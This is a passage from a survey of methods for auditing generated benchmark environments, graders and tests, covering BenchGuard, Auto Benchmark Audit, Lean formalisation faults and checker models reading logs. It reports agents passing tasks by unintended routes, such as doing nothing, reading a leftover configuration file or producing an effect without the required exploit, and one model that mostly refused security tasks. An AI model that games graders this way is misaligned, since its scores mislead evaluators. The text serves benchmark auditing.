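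In another experiment, the test writer was shown the faulty code. Without the rules, it caught none of the 24 faulty functions, down from 7 when it hadn't seen the code, because it wrote tests that matched the faulty behaviour. With the rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it had seen the code. The simplest precaution is to write the tests before the code exists, or at least to keep the code out of the test writer's prompt.

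The comparison overstates the benefit for benchmarks because the test writer had rules that the code writer lacked, and part of the gain came from that extra information. In a benchmark pipeline, the model that writes the environment usually has the full specification. On HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified programming problems, tests written from the rules caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, while tests written without them caught 14. But on six tasks closer to a benchmark environment, such as a bank ledger that must reject overdrafts, the rules raised detection from 83% to 100%.

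Having a model write the rules only partly solves the problem. When a model wrote them from the request alone, checks based on its rules detected only 47% of the faults, because it mostly restated what the request already covered. When the prompt also asked for error and boundary conditions, detection rose to 100%, but 33% of the checks on correct code were false alarms because the model had invented some of the rules. A person should review the rules about limits and errors, even if a model drafts the rest. The reviewer also needs to know what the environment is for, because a model that drafts rules from faulty code can copy the fault into them.

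Completeness matters more than length in a list of rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, detection fell from 30 of 30 to 6 of 30. A correct rule can also lead to a weak test. For a function that splits a list into chunks, the rule was that the chunk size must be at least 1. The test writer tried 0, which the code already rejected, and missed a fault that appeared only at −1. It is safer to test each limit with several values, some just past it and some far beyond.

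### Solutions that must pass and solutions that must fail

The grader also needs tests, and running complete solutions is a good way to test it together with the environment. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle constraints such as expiring tokens and rate limits, includes a reference solution for each of its 33 tasks. Each solution had to pass on ten seeds before its task entered the benchmark, and all 330 runs passed. This shows that the tasks are solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct solution to each.

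A passing reference solution doesn't show that the grader rejects wrong solutions. In the harvest game, a reference player that requests 10 units every turn scores 100 under both the correct and the faulty code. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated worlds, therefore pairs its reference solutions with *negative controls*, runs that must not pass, such as one that ends the task immediately without doing anything.

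Even established benchmarks have failed this test. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a largely hand-built customer service benchmark. In some of these tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent that outputs all the data does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%.

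An idle player correctly scores 0 in the harvest game, so this control would miss the fault. A player that asks for 30 every turn would expose it. For each rule in the list of claims, one can write a similar player that breaks that rule and otherwise plays well. If breaking the rule doesn't lower its score, either the code ignores the rule or breaking it carries no penalty.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its testbed gives agents a series of booking requests, some of which break the rules. A scripted perfect agent passed all 200 runs, but it passed none of 15 runs when the researchers corrupted a component it relied on, so the score responds to both success and failure. However, another scripted agent, which remembered nothing and booked every request, also got a perfect score in a version where a gate blocked forbidden bookings.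 In that version, the score measured the quality of the gate, not the agent's obedience. The harvest line has the same effect because it enforces the limit for the player.

### Testing the tests against a reference solution

Model-written tests have faults too, and running them against a reference solution can reveal many of these faults. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to repair 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. People had written the tasks, the original tests and the reference solutions. A model wrote additional tests to block known wrong solutions, and a second model read the code of each new test and judged whether it would work.

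The judge reported that 10 of the 11 tasks were now fixed. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. Six failed on the reference solution, one worked as intended, and one did not fit the test file's format. One of the six failing tests checked that Django's `escape()` function decodes HTML, but the function encodes it. The judge had followed the logic of the tests without noticing that they checked for behavior the software doesn't have.

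Rajan therefore added a gate that first runs each new test against the reference solution and discards the test if it fails. Of the 111 tests that models wrote in the new run, 105 gave a clear result, and 65 of those (61.9%) failed. When a test failed, the model wrote another, and with these retries the loop repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. Applying the gate to the first run's tests without asking for replacements left only 3 tasks repaired. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds.

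The count of 65 failures is reliable for this sample because it comes from running the tests. The 9 repairs are less certain. After a test passed the gate, the judge decided whether it would catch the wrong solution, but the loop never ran the test on that solution. Adding this second run would take little extra work, and it would confirm that the test rejects a wrong solution as well as accepting a correct one. A test that passes both checks can still be too strict if it requires some detail of the reference solution that isn't in the task description.

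The gate also depends on a reference solution that is more trustworthy than the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the reference solutions are fixes that the projects' developers had accepted. In a fully generated benchmark, the same model may have written both the solution and the tests, so a failure at the gate shows that they disagree but not which is wrong.

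## Comparing the instructions, the environment and the grader as written

Unlike running a test, comparing files requires neither working code nor an input that triggers the fault. In the harvest game, a careful reader with the rule and the line `min(request, 10)` side by side can see that they disagree. Few people would read hundreds of tasks this closely, but a model can do it for less than a dollar a task.

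Two systems from 2026 work this way. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which audits benchmarks where a program or a model judge scores the player's output. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which also covers plain question sets. Most of the benchmarks these systems audited were written wholly or partly by people, so the results are only indirect evidence about benchmarks generated entirely by LLMs.

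### What the model reads and what it reports

BenchGuard needs four things for each task: the instructions, the reference solution, the grader and the configuration of the environment. It puts them all into one prompt, and the model works through six steps:

1. Work out from the instructions what the output should be.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instructions.
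3. Trace the grader, and check that it measures what the instructions ask for and accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instructions.
5. Look for wrong file paths, missing packages and similar problems in the environment.
6. Merge duplicate findings and report the rest.

In step 4, the model reports only choices that a player would have to guess, such as a statistical threshold. It ignores details that a player could discover by opening the data, such as column names. To keep the counts meaningful, step 6 counts two findings as one if a single fix would resolve both, and counts one finding as two if a fix could resolve half of it and leave the other half.

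In Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads the benchmark and writes a standard record for each task, with the instructions and the paths to the grader, the reference solution and any data. Another agent opens those files and compares them. If the grader uses code from a helper file elsewhere in the repository, the agent can open that file too. BenchGuard uses a single prompt, so it can check the helper file only if someone has included it.

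| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fault categories | Reference solution, grader, instructions, environment (14 subcategories) | Instructions, environment, grader |
| Severity | Low, medium, high, critical | 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (major) |
| Required evidence | File, line numbers and the code itself | File paths, with a note on each |
| Also in each finding | Bug or warning, confidence from 0 to 1, recommended fix | Why the problem matters, suggested fix |
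| Cost | Under $15 for 50 tasks with five models | About $0.60 a task |

BenchGuard reserves "critical" for tasks that are impossible or fundamentally broken, and "high" for faults that change the score of a valid solution. It drops findings with a confidence below 0.3, and requires a specific line that contradicts a specific statement for a confidence of 0.8 or more. These scores aren't calibrated, so 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such findings are real.

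Auto Benchmark Audit bases severity on whether five hypothetical competent developers, who see the instructions but not the tests, could work out what the tests require. If most of them could, the task is sound, however hard it is. If they could do so only with some investigation, the issue is minor. The issue is major if no amount of expertise would help, or if the tests measure something other than the stated goal.

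One BenchGuard default suits generated benchmarks poorly. When a problem could count as a fault in either the instructions or the reference solution, BenchGuard attributes it to the instructions. This makes sense when an expert wrote a working program and then described it too briefly. In a generated benchmark the specification usually came first, so the same default could lead someone to rewrite a correct rule to match faulty code.

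### BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks

ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. Tu and colleagues found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an answer that followed the instructions would fail.

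Tu and colleagues also report how many of the 12 defects each of five models found. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 (83.3%). These counts are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many defects BenchGuard misses, because BenchGuard itself had found all 12.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues and checked which ones BenchGuard had also reported. For 20 of the 24 issues (again 83.3%), at least one of the five models produced an exact match. The best single model, again Opus 4.6, matched 13 (54.2%).

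The two papers give different recall figures for BenchGuard (recall is the share of known faults that a checker finds) because Tu and colleagues give the combined result of five models as their main figure, while Wang and colleagues quote the 54.2% from Opus 4.6 alone, the only model they used to run their own system. Wang and colleagues' system matched 15 of the 24 issues (62.5%), two more than BenchGuard with Opus 4.6. That difference is too small to show which system is better.

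Combining five models also gives reviewers more to read, since together the models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Only 11 of the 24 issues had an exact match from at least three models, so a majority vote would have lost nearly half of the combined matches. The match counts also depend on which model judged whether a finding and an expert revision described the same problem. When Tu and colleagues used two other models as judges, the combined result fell from 20 issues to 19 and 17.

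In 21 of the 24 issues, the instructions left out a detail, such as which statistical method to use, so the result is good evidence that models notice missing details. It provides little evidence about faulty graders and none about code that breaks a clearly stated rule.

Tu and colleagues also sorted the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. Most were of little use, including 112 general complaints about grading that showed no actual harm and 48 objections to reasonable scientific choices. But 24 described a concrete contradiction that would change the answer, and these pointed to probable faults in five tasks. In one, the grader removed the minus sign from answers. In another, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged the missing samples, but the expert reviewers had not. Sorting all the findings took less than an hour,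 which was worthwhile even for a benchmark that experts had already reviewed.

### A survey of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the release reports of leading models and from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, read only the files. It reported major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

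| Domain | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Mathematics tasks usually have a single numerical answer, so a grader can go wrong in few ways, and 65% of the issues in these tasks were in the instructions. In safety and alignment tasks, about half of the issues were in the graders, which often rely on a model judge or a list of criteria.

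Within the 42.2% for safety and alignment, rates vary widely between benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in 115 of 116 tasks from PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 from BenchmarkCards, but only 6 of 200 from SAGE-Eval. When nearly every task in a benchmark has a major issue, the most likely explanation is that the tasks share one fault, such as a flaw in a common grader, or that the benchmark doesn't fit the audit's criteria. There are therefore probably far fewer independent faults than affected tasks.

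The findings include both false fails and false passes. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, the player must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs control the keyboard. The test connects only through `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that isn't in the instructions, so it rejects many valid set-ups. In a task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, the player must name three researchers who meet certain conditions. The grader checks only two of the three names, and because those names are common, it also accepts people who share them but don't meet the conditions.

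### How often the findings are right

To measure recall, Wang and colleagues used fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed for 22 tasks. They set aside four tasks where the fix only adjusted resources or repaired the reference solution, and extracted 21 issues from the rest. Their system matched 14 of these exactly (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. In this test, the system used Opus 4.6 and read recorded runs as well as files.

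One of the four issues it missed entirely was in a database task, where the grader required the database file to be unchanged but the instructions didn't forbid changing it. Another was a set of leftover files that let players cheat in a task about the version-control program Git.

Wang and colleagues stress that the maintainers worked without seeing their findings, but the maintainers may have had help from a different model. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an agent-assisted audit that proposed repairs to the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0. If some of the 21 fixes came from that audit, the 66.7% partly measures agreement between two model-based audits and would overstate recall for faults that models tend to overlook.

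To measure precision (the share of findings that are right), people reviewed 56 major findings from the files-only audit. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. An appendix gives the sample size as 54, but no whole number of findings out of 54 rounds to 73%. Reviewers fully agreed with 63% of minor findings, and with 92% of the 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified for which the auditor had also read recorded runs.

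All 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none in the safety or medical domains, so humans did not check the two highest rates in the survey. If a quarter of the flagged tasks across the survey were false alarms, the overall rate would fall from 25.7% to about 19%, although any faults the auditor missed would raise it.

A second model can screen the findings before a person reads them. In *Veritas* (2026), a model auditor wrote 723 findings about graders from their source code, and another model, given only the finding and the code, tried to refute each one. The researchers also ran counterexamples for 70 of the findings, which is a better check because it doesn't rely on another model's reading. They concluded that the auditor tended to overstate how serious faults were but rarely reported ones that didn't exist. For example, one grader for gene analysis did not lower the player's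 score for wrongly reported genes.

### Reading recorded runs as well as files

Auto Benchmark Audit has a mode in which the auditor also reads recorded runs and the test output from each one. Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without this material on eight benchmarks. With it, the share of tasks with major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher on average, and the share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower.

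When the audit with recorded runs found a major issue, the files-only audit had also found one in 53% of cases on average, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues see this as support for the files-only mode, but that mode also missed or downgraded nearly half of those issues. Some faults, such as an external web page that has changed since the task was written, appear only when the task runs. Others, such as test files that a player could read, were mostly visible to the files-only audit. Part of the disagreement may also be chance, since a model can report different issues when it reads the same files twice.

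BenchGuard's results suggest the level of detail in the records matters. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues added a player's complete program, and Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 known defects instead of 10. On BIXBench, they added only short summaries of the runs, and the same model's exact matches fell from 13 to 8, though the five models together improved from 20 to 21.

### Broken tasks or hard tasks

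Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks and recalculated published scores, using the flags from the audit with recorded runs. Without any of the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading system on each benchmark shows how much depends on the minor issues:

| Leading system on | Original score | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
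|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

When Wang and colleagues removed tasks with issues from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but the order below them changed. Warp, a coding agent, fell from 11th place to 15th when they removed only the tasks with major issues, but rose to fourth when they also removed those with minor ones. Only two points had originally separated fifth place from 15th, so small changes in the set of tasks were enough to reorder these systems. The new rankings are therefore only as trustworthy as the choice of which tasks to remove.

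Removing any group of tasks with a below-average success rate raises the average, so the higher averages are not evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. Hard tasks have low success rates too. Under the criteria, the auditor should give a hard but clear task a severity of 0, but it may not always be able to tell a hard task from a faulty one, especially when it can see that a player failed.

The leading system's increase to 84.1% depends on extra flags from an auditor that had seen in the recorded runs which attempts failed. The files-only audit found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks would have raised the system's score to at most 82.7%, and to that only if it had failed all 21.

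Wang and colleagues tested whether the auditor had raised those flags simply because the player failed the tasks. If so, the player would have failed nearly all the flagged tasks. But on most of the benchmarks, it had passed a noticeable share of them, sometimes a larger share than in the files-only audit. This is reasonable evidence that the auditor wasn't just relabelling failures as faults. The flagged tasks may still have been harder than the others, because players pass some hard tasks too.

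A more direct test is to repair the faulty tasks and run the same models again. The ScienceAgentBench team repaired its benchmark after BenchGuard's findings. Of the five scores from small models that Tu and colleagues list, four rose by 0.3 to 2.0 points and one fell by 1.9 points. These changes are much smaller than those from removing tasks, although the benchmarks and models also differ.

### Exact checks and a model filter for Lean problems

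In benchmarks of theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, part of the comparison between files is exact. The player has to prove a statement written in Lean, and Lean checks the proof. But Lean can't check whether the statement matches the original problem in English. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five such benchmarks. They note that most Lean benchmarks come from models translating English into Lean, so this evidence is closer to generated environments than the audits above are.

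One problem defines a set M of numbers of the form a² + 1 and a set N of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The player has to prove that N contains everything in M. The number 2 is in M, and also in N because b = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0, so 9 − 12 is 0 and b = 3 gives 5. No value of b gives 2, so the Lean statement is false and nobody can prove it, but Lean accepts the file without an error.

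Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such traps. One finds every subtraction of natural numbers, tries to prove that the result can't go below zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Others look for division by zero, for assumptions that contradict one another, and for specific numbers that make a statement false. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a machine-checked certificate that the problem is defective, so no reviewer has to judge them. Half of the 398 come from a single benchmark that stated facts as axioms, which a player can cite without proof. The 13 versions overlap, so the totals count some faults more than once.

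Many of the remaining findings are false alarms, often because a definition elsewhere in the file contains a condition that makes the operation safe. A model therefore reads the surrounding code to check for such a condition. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 cut the warnings from 427 to 277, leaving about a third fewer to read. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it kept every fault they had confirmed. But in their test on 55 hand-labelled warnings, the same model dismissed 7 of the 42 real faults, so filtering warnings this way probably loses some real faults.

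Having a model compare the English and the Lean directly worked much less well. On 92 problems with known faults, six model set-ups found 80% to 91% of the faults, but only 20% to 30% of their flags were right. They did best with missing assumptions and wrong definitions, and worst when the translation had changed the meaning of the problem. Where an exact check is possible, it makes sense to run it first and use the model only for questions the check can't settle.

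The Lean study also includes a small version of the repair test, in which Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved 3 and the other 2. The faults had blocked some solutions, but most of the problems were still too hard for these small models. Deleting all 20 would have raised the scores more than repairing them did, which is also the concern about deleting flagged tasks elsewhere.

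Repairs can also lower scores. Some statements in the ProofNet benchmark were weaker than the original problems and so easier to prove, and the models' pass rates fell on the corrected version.

### Faults in the environment's own code

Both of the large auditing systems might miss the harvest line. BenchGuard's environment category covers packages, file paths and computing resources. Auto Benchmark Audit's category covers conflicts between the environment and the instructions, but its examples involve missing tools and files. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, 2026) point out that neither system has a category for a tool that reports success without making the change it promises. They add that the systems might still detect such a fault in practice.

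One example comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One of its tools adds mobile data to a phone line, and the tool's documentation requires the line to be active. The code for that check is commented out, so the tool also works on suspended lines. Auto Benchmark Audit found no major issues in the 114 telecom tasks it read from this benchmark. That may be correct by its own criteria, because no reference solution uses the tool on a suspended line.

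Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 action sequences to trigger the fault. Each one suspends a line, adds data to it and then restores it. The grader gave all of them full marks with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the tool was repaired. Because the sequences were designed to trigger the fault, the result doesn't show how often real players would run into it.

Reading can find these faults if the auditor compares the right files. Bellibatlu and colleagues found seven of their eight confirmed faults by reading the code. A simple program that scans tool code for suspicious patterns, such as a commented-out check, flagged 14 of 17 faulty places, although they had modelled some of its patterns on faults they already knew. For a generated environment, the auditor should read the environment's source code as well as the instructions and the grader, and compare each action's effect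 with the rule that describes it.

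## Using a checker model to read interaction logs

An interaction log makes it easier to compare an action's effect with the rule that describes it, because the log records what the program did. Someone reading the source code has to work out what the program would do with a given input. A checker model can read the log alongside the rule and judge whether they agree, but it will miss any fault that no logged action triggers.

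### The procedure

The method has six steps:

1. List the rules in the specification, and choose actions that exercise each rule, including some that break it.
2. Run the actions. For each one, record its arguments, the state before and after, and the observation that the player received.
3. Have a program work out the difference between the two states, because a model can overlook one changed field among hundreds.
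4. Give the checker one rule, in its original wording, with the log entries that bear on it.
5. Ask for a verdict, the log line that supports it, and the result that the rule required. The checker should also be free to answer that the rule doesn't cover the case.
6. Ask again, or ask several models, and have a person read the cases where the answers differ.

The recorded states should come from the program's stored data, not from its messages to the player. If the harvest game reports the requested amount as the amount granted, a checker that reads only the messages will get the granted amount wrong. The log should also mark any actions that come from the grader rather than the player.

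Here are four turns from the faulty harvest game:

| Turn | Request | Total before | Total after | Difference | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | +8 | 8 granted |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 | +10 | 10 granted |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 28 | +10 | 10 granted |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 33 | +5 | 5 granted |

The checker receives these entries and the rule, which says that the game refuses any request above 10 and the player gets nothing that turn. It should answer "fail", quote the line "request 30, granted 10" as evidence, and give 0 as the required result. The other three turns follow the rule, so a log without turn 3 would pass.

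The wording of the question also affects what the checker flags. If someone shortens the rule to "the game enforces a limit of 10 units a turn", turn 3 is consistent with it, so the checker has no reason to flag that turn.

For this rule, a short program would be faster and more reliable than a model. A checker model is more useful for rules without an exact expected value, such as one that requires the game to explain every refusal clearly.

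Suppose a checker catches a fault in 80% of readings and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound entries. If its readings were independent, a majority vote of three would catch the fault about 90% of the time and cut false alarms to about 3%. But a model that accepts trimming as a sensible way to enforce a limit will probably accept it every time. Votes from different models should help more, although Mehta's bug-fixing study found that different models make some of the same misreadings.

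### One model calls the tools and another judges

Song and colleagues automated most of this procedure for the generated environments described earlier. One model receives the list of tools and the current state, but not the source code. It makes one call at a time, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. After each call, the checker model reads the tool's source code, the returned result and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved as expected.

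Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, used the same design to build RUT-Bench, a benchmark of 59 model-written environments. It tests how agents deal with vague, impatient or inconsistent users. The published prompts show what each model receives:

| | Model that calls the tools | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the environment | Yes | Yes |
| Rules | No | Yes |
| Source code | No | The called tool, and the definitions at the top of the file |
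| State | No | Before, after and the difference |
| Result of each call | Yes | Yes |
| Verdicts on earlier calls | Yes | No |

The checker outputs its reasoning and then a one-word verdict. *Pass* means the tool fully meets expectations. *Warning* means it works but lacks something, such as input validation or a boundary check. *Fail* covers major logic errors, wrong state changes, unhandled exceptions and violations of the environment's rules.

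In the harvest game, the model that makes the calls would have no information about the limit of 10. But its prompt includes an instruction to try extreme and out-of-range values, so it would probably request something like 1,000,000 and trigger the fault by chance. It would be less likely to test a rule that applies only to a particular combination of conditions, such as a refund for gold members within 24 hours of booking.

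The checker would then have the rule, the line `min(request, 10)` and an increase of 10 units. The definitions above make this a Fail, but an oversized request that succeeds also looks like a missing boundary check, which the prompt lists under Warning. So anyone using this prompt should read the warnings as well as the failures, or tell the checker that a broken rule is always a Fail.

The checker also receives the source code of only one tool at a time, so it may miss a fault in how two tools work together. For example, a cancellation tool may correctly free a seat while the search tool reads an old list and still shows the flight as full. The rules given to the checker are part of the generated environment too, so they may already differ from the original wording. If the planning model had changed "refuse" to "limit to 10", the code would match the rule that the checker received. Step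 4 of the procedure therefore calls for the original wording.

Song and colleagues ran 100 calls on each of 266 environments and kept the 191 that scored above their threshold. Assessing each environment with GPT-4.1-mini used about 1.76 million tokens and cost $0.77, or less than a cent per call. The assessment made up about three-quarters of the total cost of building an environment.

The 28% rejection rate does not measure how often silent mismatches occur. When another model sorted the failed calls, the largest group was type errors and missing attributes, which an ordinary test run would often expose. Inconsistent state handling, which is closer to a silent mismatch, came second.

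Neither paper reports the precision or recall of its checker. Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the environments they kept. The ratings averaged above 8.5 on each of three measures, including whether each tool's code matched its description. They write that these ratings agree closely with human judgment, but give no figure for the agreement. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't measure how many faulty rules the checker passed.

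The papers also use the verdicts differently. Song and colleagues average them, so an environment with one broken tool can still pass. Yang and colleagues revise each environment until every call passes, which is safer, but means a single false alarm forces an unnecessary revision. If a checker wrongly fails 2% of sound calls, independently, an environment with no faults has an 87% chance of at least one false failure in 100 calls. It would be better to have a person or a test confirm each Fail, and to reject the environment if even one is real.

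### Starting from a chosen state

Some rules apply only in states that a series of separate calls is unlikely to reach. GameGen-Verifier, a system by Jia and colleagues, avoids this problem by writing a chosen state directly into a running game. It turns each claim from the specification into one or more short tests. For example, it can test a claim about collisions at several speeds. For each test, the system launches a separate copy of the game, sets the state, performs a few actions and judges the result.

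The judge is a model that reads screenshots and logs. When the expected result is a condition on stored values, a program can also check it. If a claim fails, the system marks as failed the part of the specification the claim came from and any part that depends on the failed behaviour.

Jia and colleagues compared this with two versions of an agent that plays the game normally. One chose what to check, while the other had to continue until it had judged every part of the specification or run out of retries. The table gives agreement with the human players and average time per run for the same 100 games written by Claude Code.

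| Underlying agent | GameGen-Verifier | Player that must cover everything | Player that chooses what to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 92.2%, 443 s | 58.8%, 7,356 s | 1.1%, 387 s |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 90.2%, 513 s | 57.6%, 8,245 s | 1.3%, 552 s |
| Claude Code with Kimi 2.6 | 86.6%, 614 s | 51.0%, 9,072 s | 3.3%, 537 s |

The agent usually stopped after checking a few easy parts, and each part it left unverified counted as a disagreement, so the near-zero figures in the last column do not mean that it was almost always wrong.

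The comparison is less one-sided for someone looking for faults. With GPT-5.4, a pass from the player that had to cover everything was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for GameGen-Verifier. If the published rates pool all the parts together, the player wrongly passed about 7% of the faulty parts with GPT-5.4 and 14% with Opus 4.6, while GameGen-Verifier wrongly passed about 40% and 51%.

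The player also withheld passes far too often. With GPT-5.4, it did not pass 52% of the sound parts, so most of the parts it didn't pass were sound. GameGen-Verifier made no such errors with either GPT-5.4 or Opus, so the rules that need a second check are the important ones it passes.

Much of the speed comes from running many short tests in parallel. A separate program schedules the tests and retries those that break down. When a coding agent managed the same tests through its own helper agents, a run took 1,293 seconds instead of 457. Jia and colleagues report times but not monetary costs.

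Setting the state directly requires access to the game's code, and so far the method has only been tried on browser games. It can also create situations that no player could reach. In the harvest game, a total of 90 on turn 2 is impossible, so a fault that appeared only in that state would not affect anyone's score.

### What evaluators have found in their logs

Evaluators usually already have many logs from the agents they have tested. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs for cheating, which includes any success by a route the task's designers did not intend. Some of these successes are also silent mismatches, because the grader accepts something the task excludes. The benchmarks in these logs came mainly from security competitions and real software, not from generated environments.

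The clearest example is CVE-Bench, a security benchmark where the agent must use a specified software vulnerability to produce a certain effect on a test server. The grader checks only for the effect, and CAISI found that several models passed by producing it another way. Different models did this on the same few tasks, which suggests that the fault lay in those tasks rather than in one model's behavior. In another benchmark, agents found an answer in a configuration file left in the environment by mistake.

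CAISI's system gives each log to three reviewer models, along with a list of behaviours to look for, the original score and the intended solution. For every behaviour it finds, each reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system averages the confidence scores, and the published results include only cases with an average of at least 5. People confirmed every success that CAISI reported as cheating, but the system may have missed other cases.

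Several of CAISI's practical lessons apply to any checker:

- Start with reviewers that flag too much. People can discard false alarms, but they never see what the reviewers missed.
- Look at cases where the reviewers disagree, because these often reveal an unclear rule in the instructions they received.
- Include the intended solution. Without it, the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones.
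- Give examples of what to flag and what to leave alone.

The review also exposed faults in the task instructions. CVE-Bench told agents not to look up any additional details of the vulnerability, but CAISI thought it was reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code. CAISI rewrote this rule and added another requiring agents to use the specified vulnerability. The reviewers then raised fewer false alarms, presumably because the rules were clearer.

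The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked more broadly for anything that made its scores misleading. It reviewed 6,390 logs from nine models on 71 security tasks. Its researchers first read a sample of failed runs by hand, then counted simple features of all the logs, and only then used a model to search for particular statements.

The counts alone revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long, and nearly all of the model's messages in those logs were refusals. It called the answer submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to refuse. The environment worked properly, but the score was weak evidence of whether the model could have solved those tasks. The researchers also looked for suspiciously short logs, which could have meant a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

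For the model search, GPT-4.1 read 90 logs one message at a time and answered a separate question about each statement. This cost about £30 per statement. At the same rate, searching all 6,390 logs would cost about £2,100 per statement, though probably less because the 90 logs came from long, failed runs. The researchers checked the results only by looking at a few examples. The search covered the agents' messages but not the tools' replies, so it could not have detected the harvest fault.

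Logs have also revealed graders that are too strict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several organisations. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the accepted range for numerical answers was so narrow that the benchmark understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. In a security evaluation, installing some missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

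### Telling an environment fault from an agent's failure

When a run fails, the agent may have made a mistake or the benchmark may have been wrong. Kirgis and colleagues wrote an explicit procedure for deciding between them and applied it to the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the largely hand-built customer service benchmark. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. These helped them write the instructions for the checker, which reads the log, the airline's policy and the answer key:

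1. If the benchmark did not mark the run as a failure, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, blame the agent and stop. Where the policy is ambiguous, give the agent the benefit of the doubt.
3. If the agent ignored an essential part of the user's request, blame the agent and stop.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark. The answer key may conflict with the policy or with the data that the tools returned, or it may insist on one reading of an ambiguous request.
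5. Blame the benchmark only if such a fault is the best explanation for the failure.

After checking the results by hand, Kirgis and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the data, the tools or the grading. One faulty tool was supposed to upgrade a passenger's cabin but changed only the price, an error that closely resembles the one in the harvest line.

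The performance measure was the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. The average for 13 models rose from 20.8% on all the tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Some increase was inevitable because the search began with tasks that agents tended to fail, but an average this close to zero suggests that the faulty tasks were nearly impossible to pass reliably.

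The next table compares several reviews with the hand-checked list of 25. The figures for tasks that both models flagged are lower bounds calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
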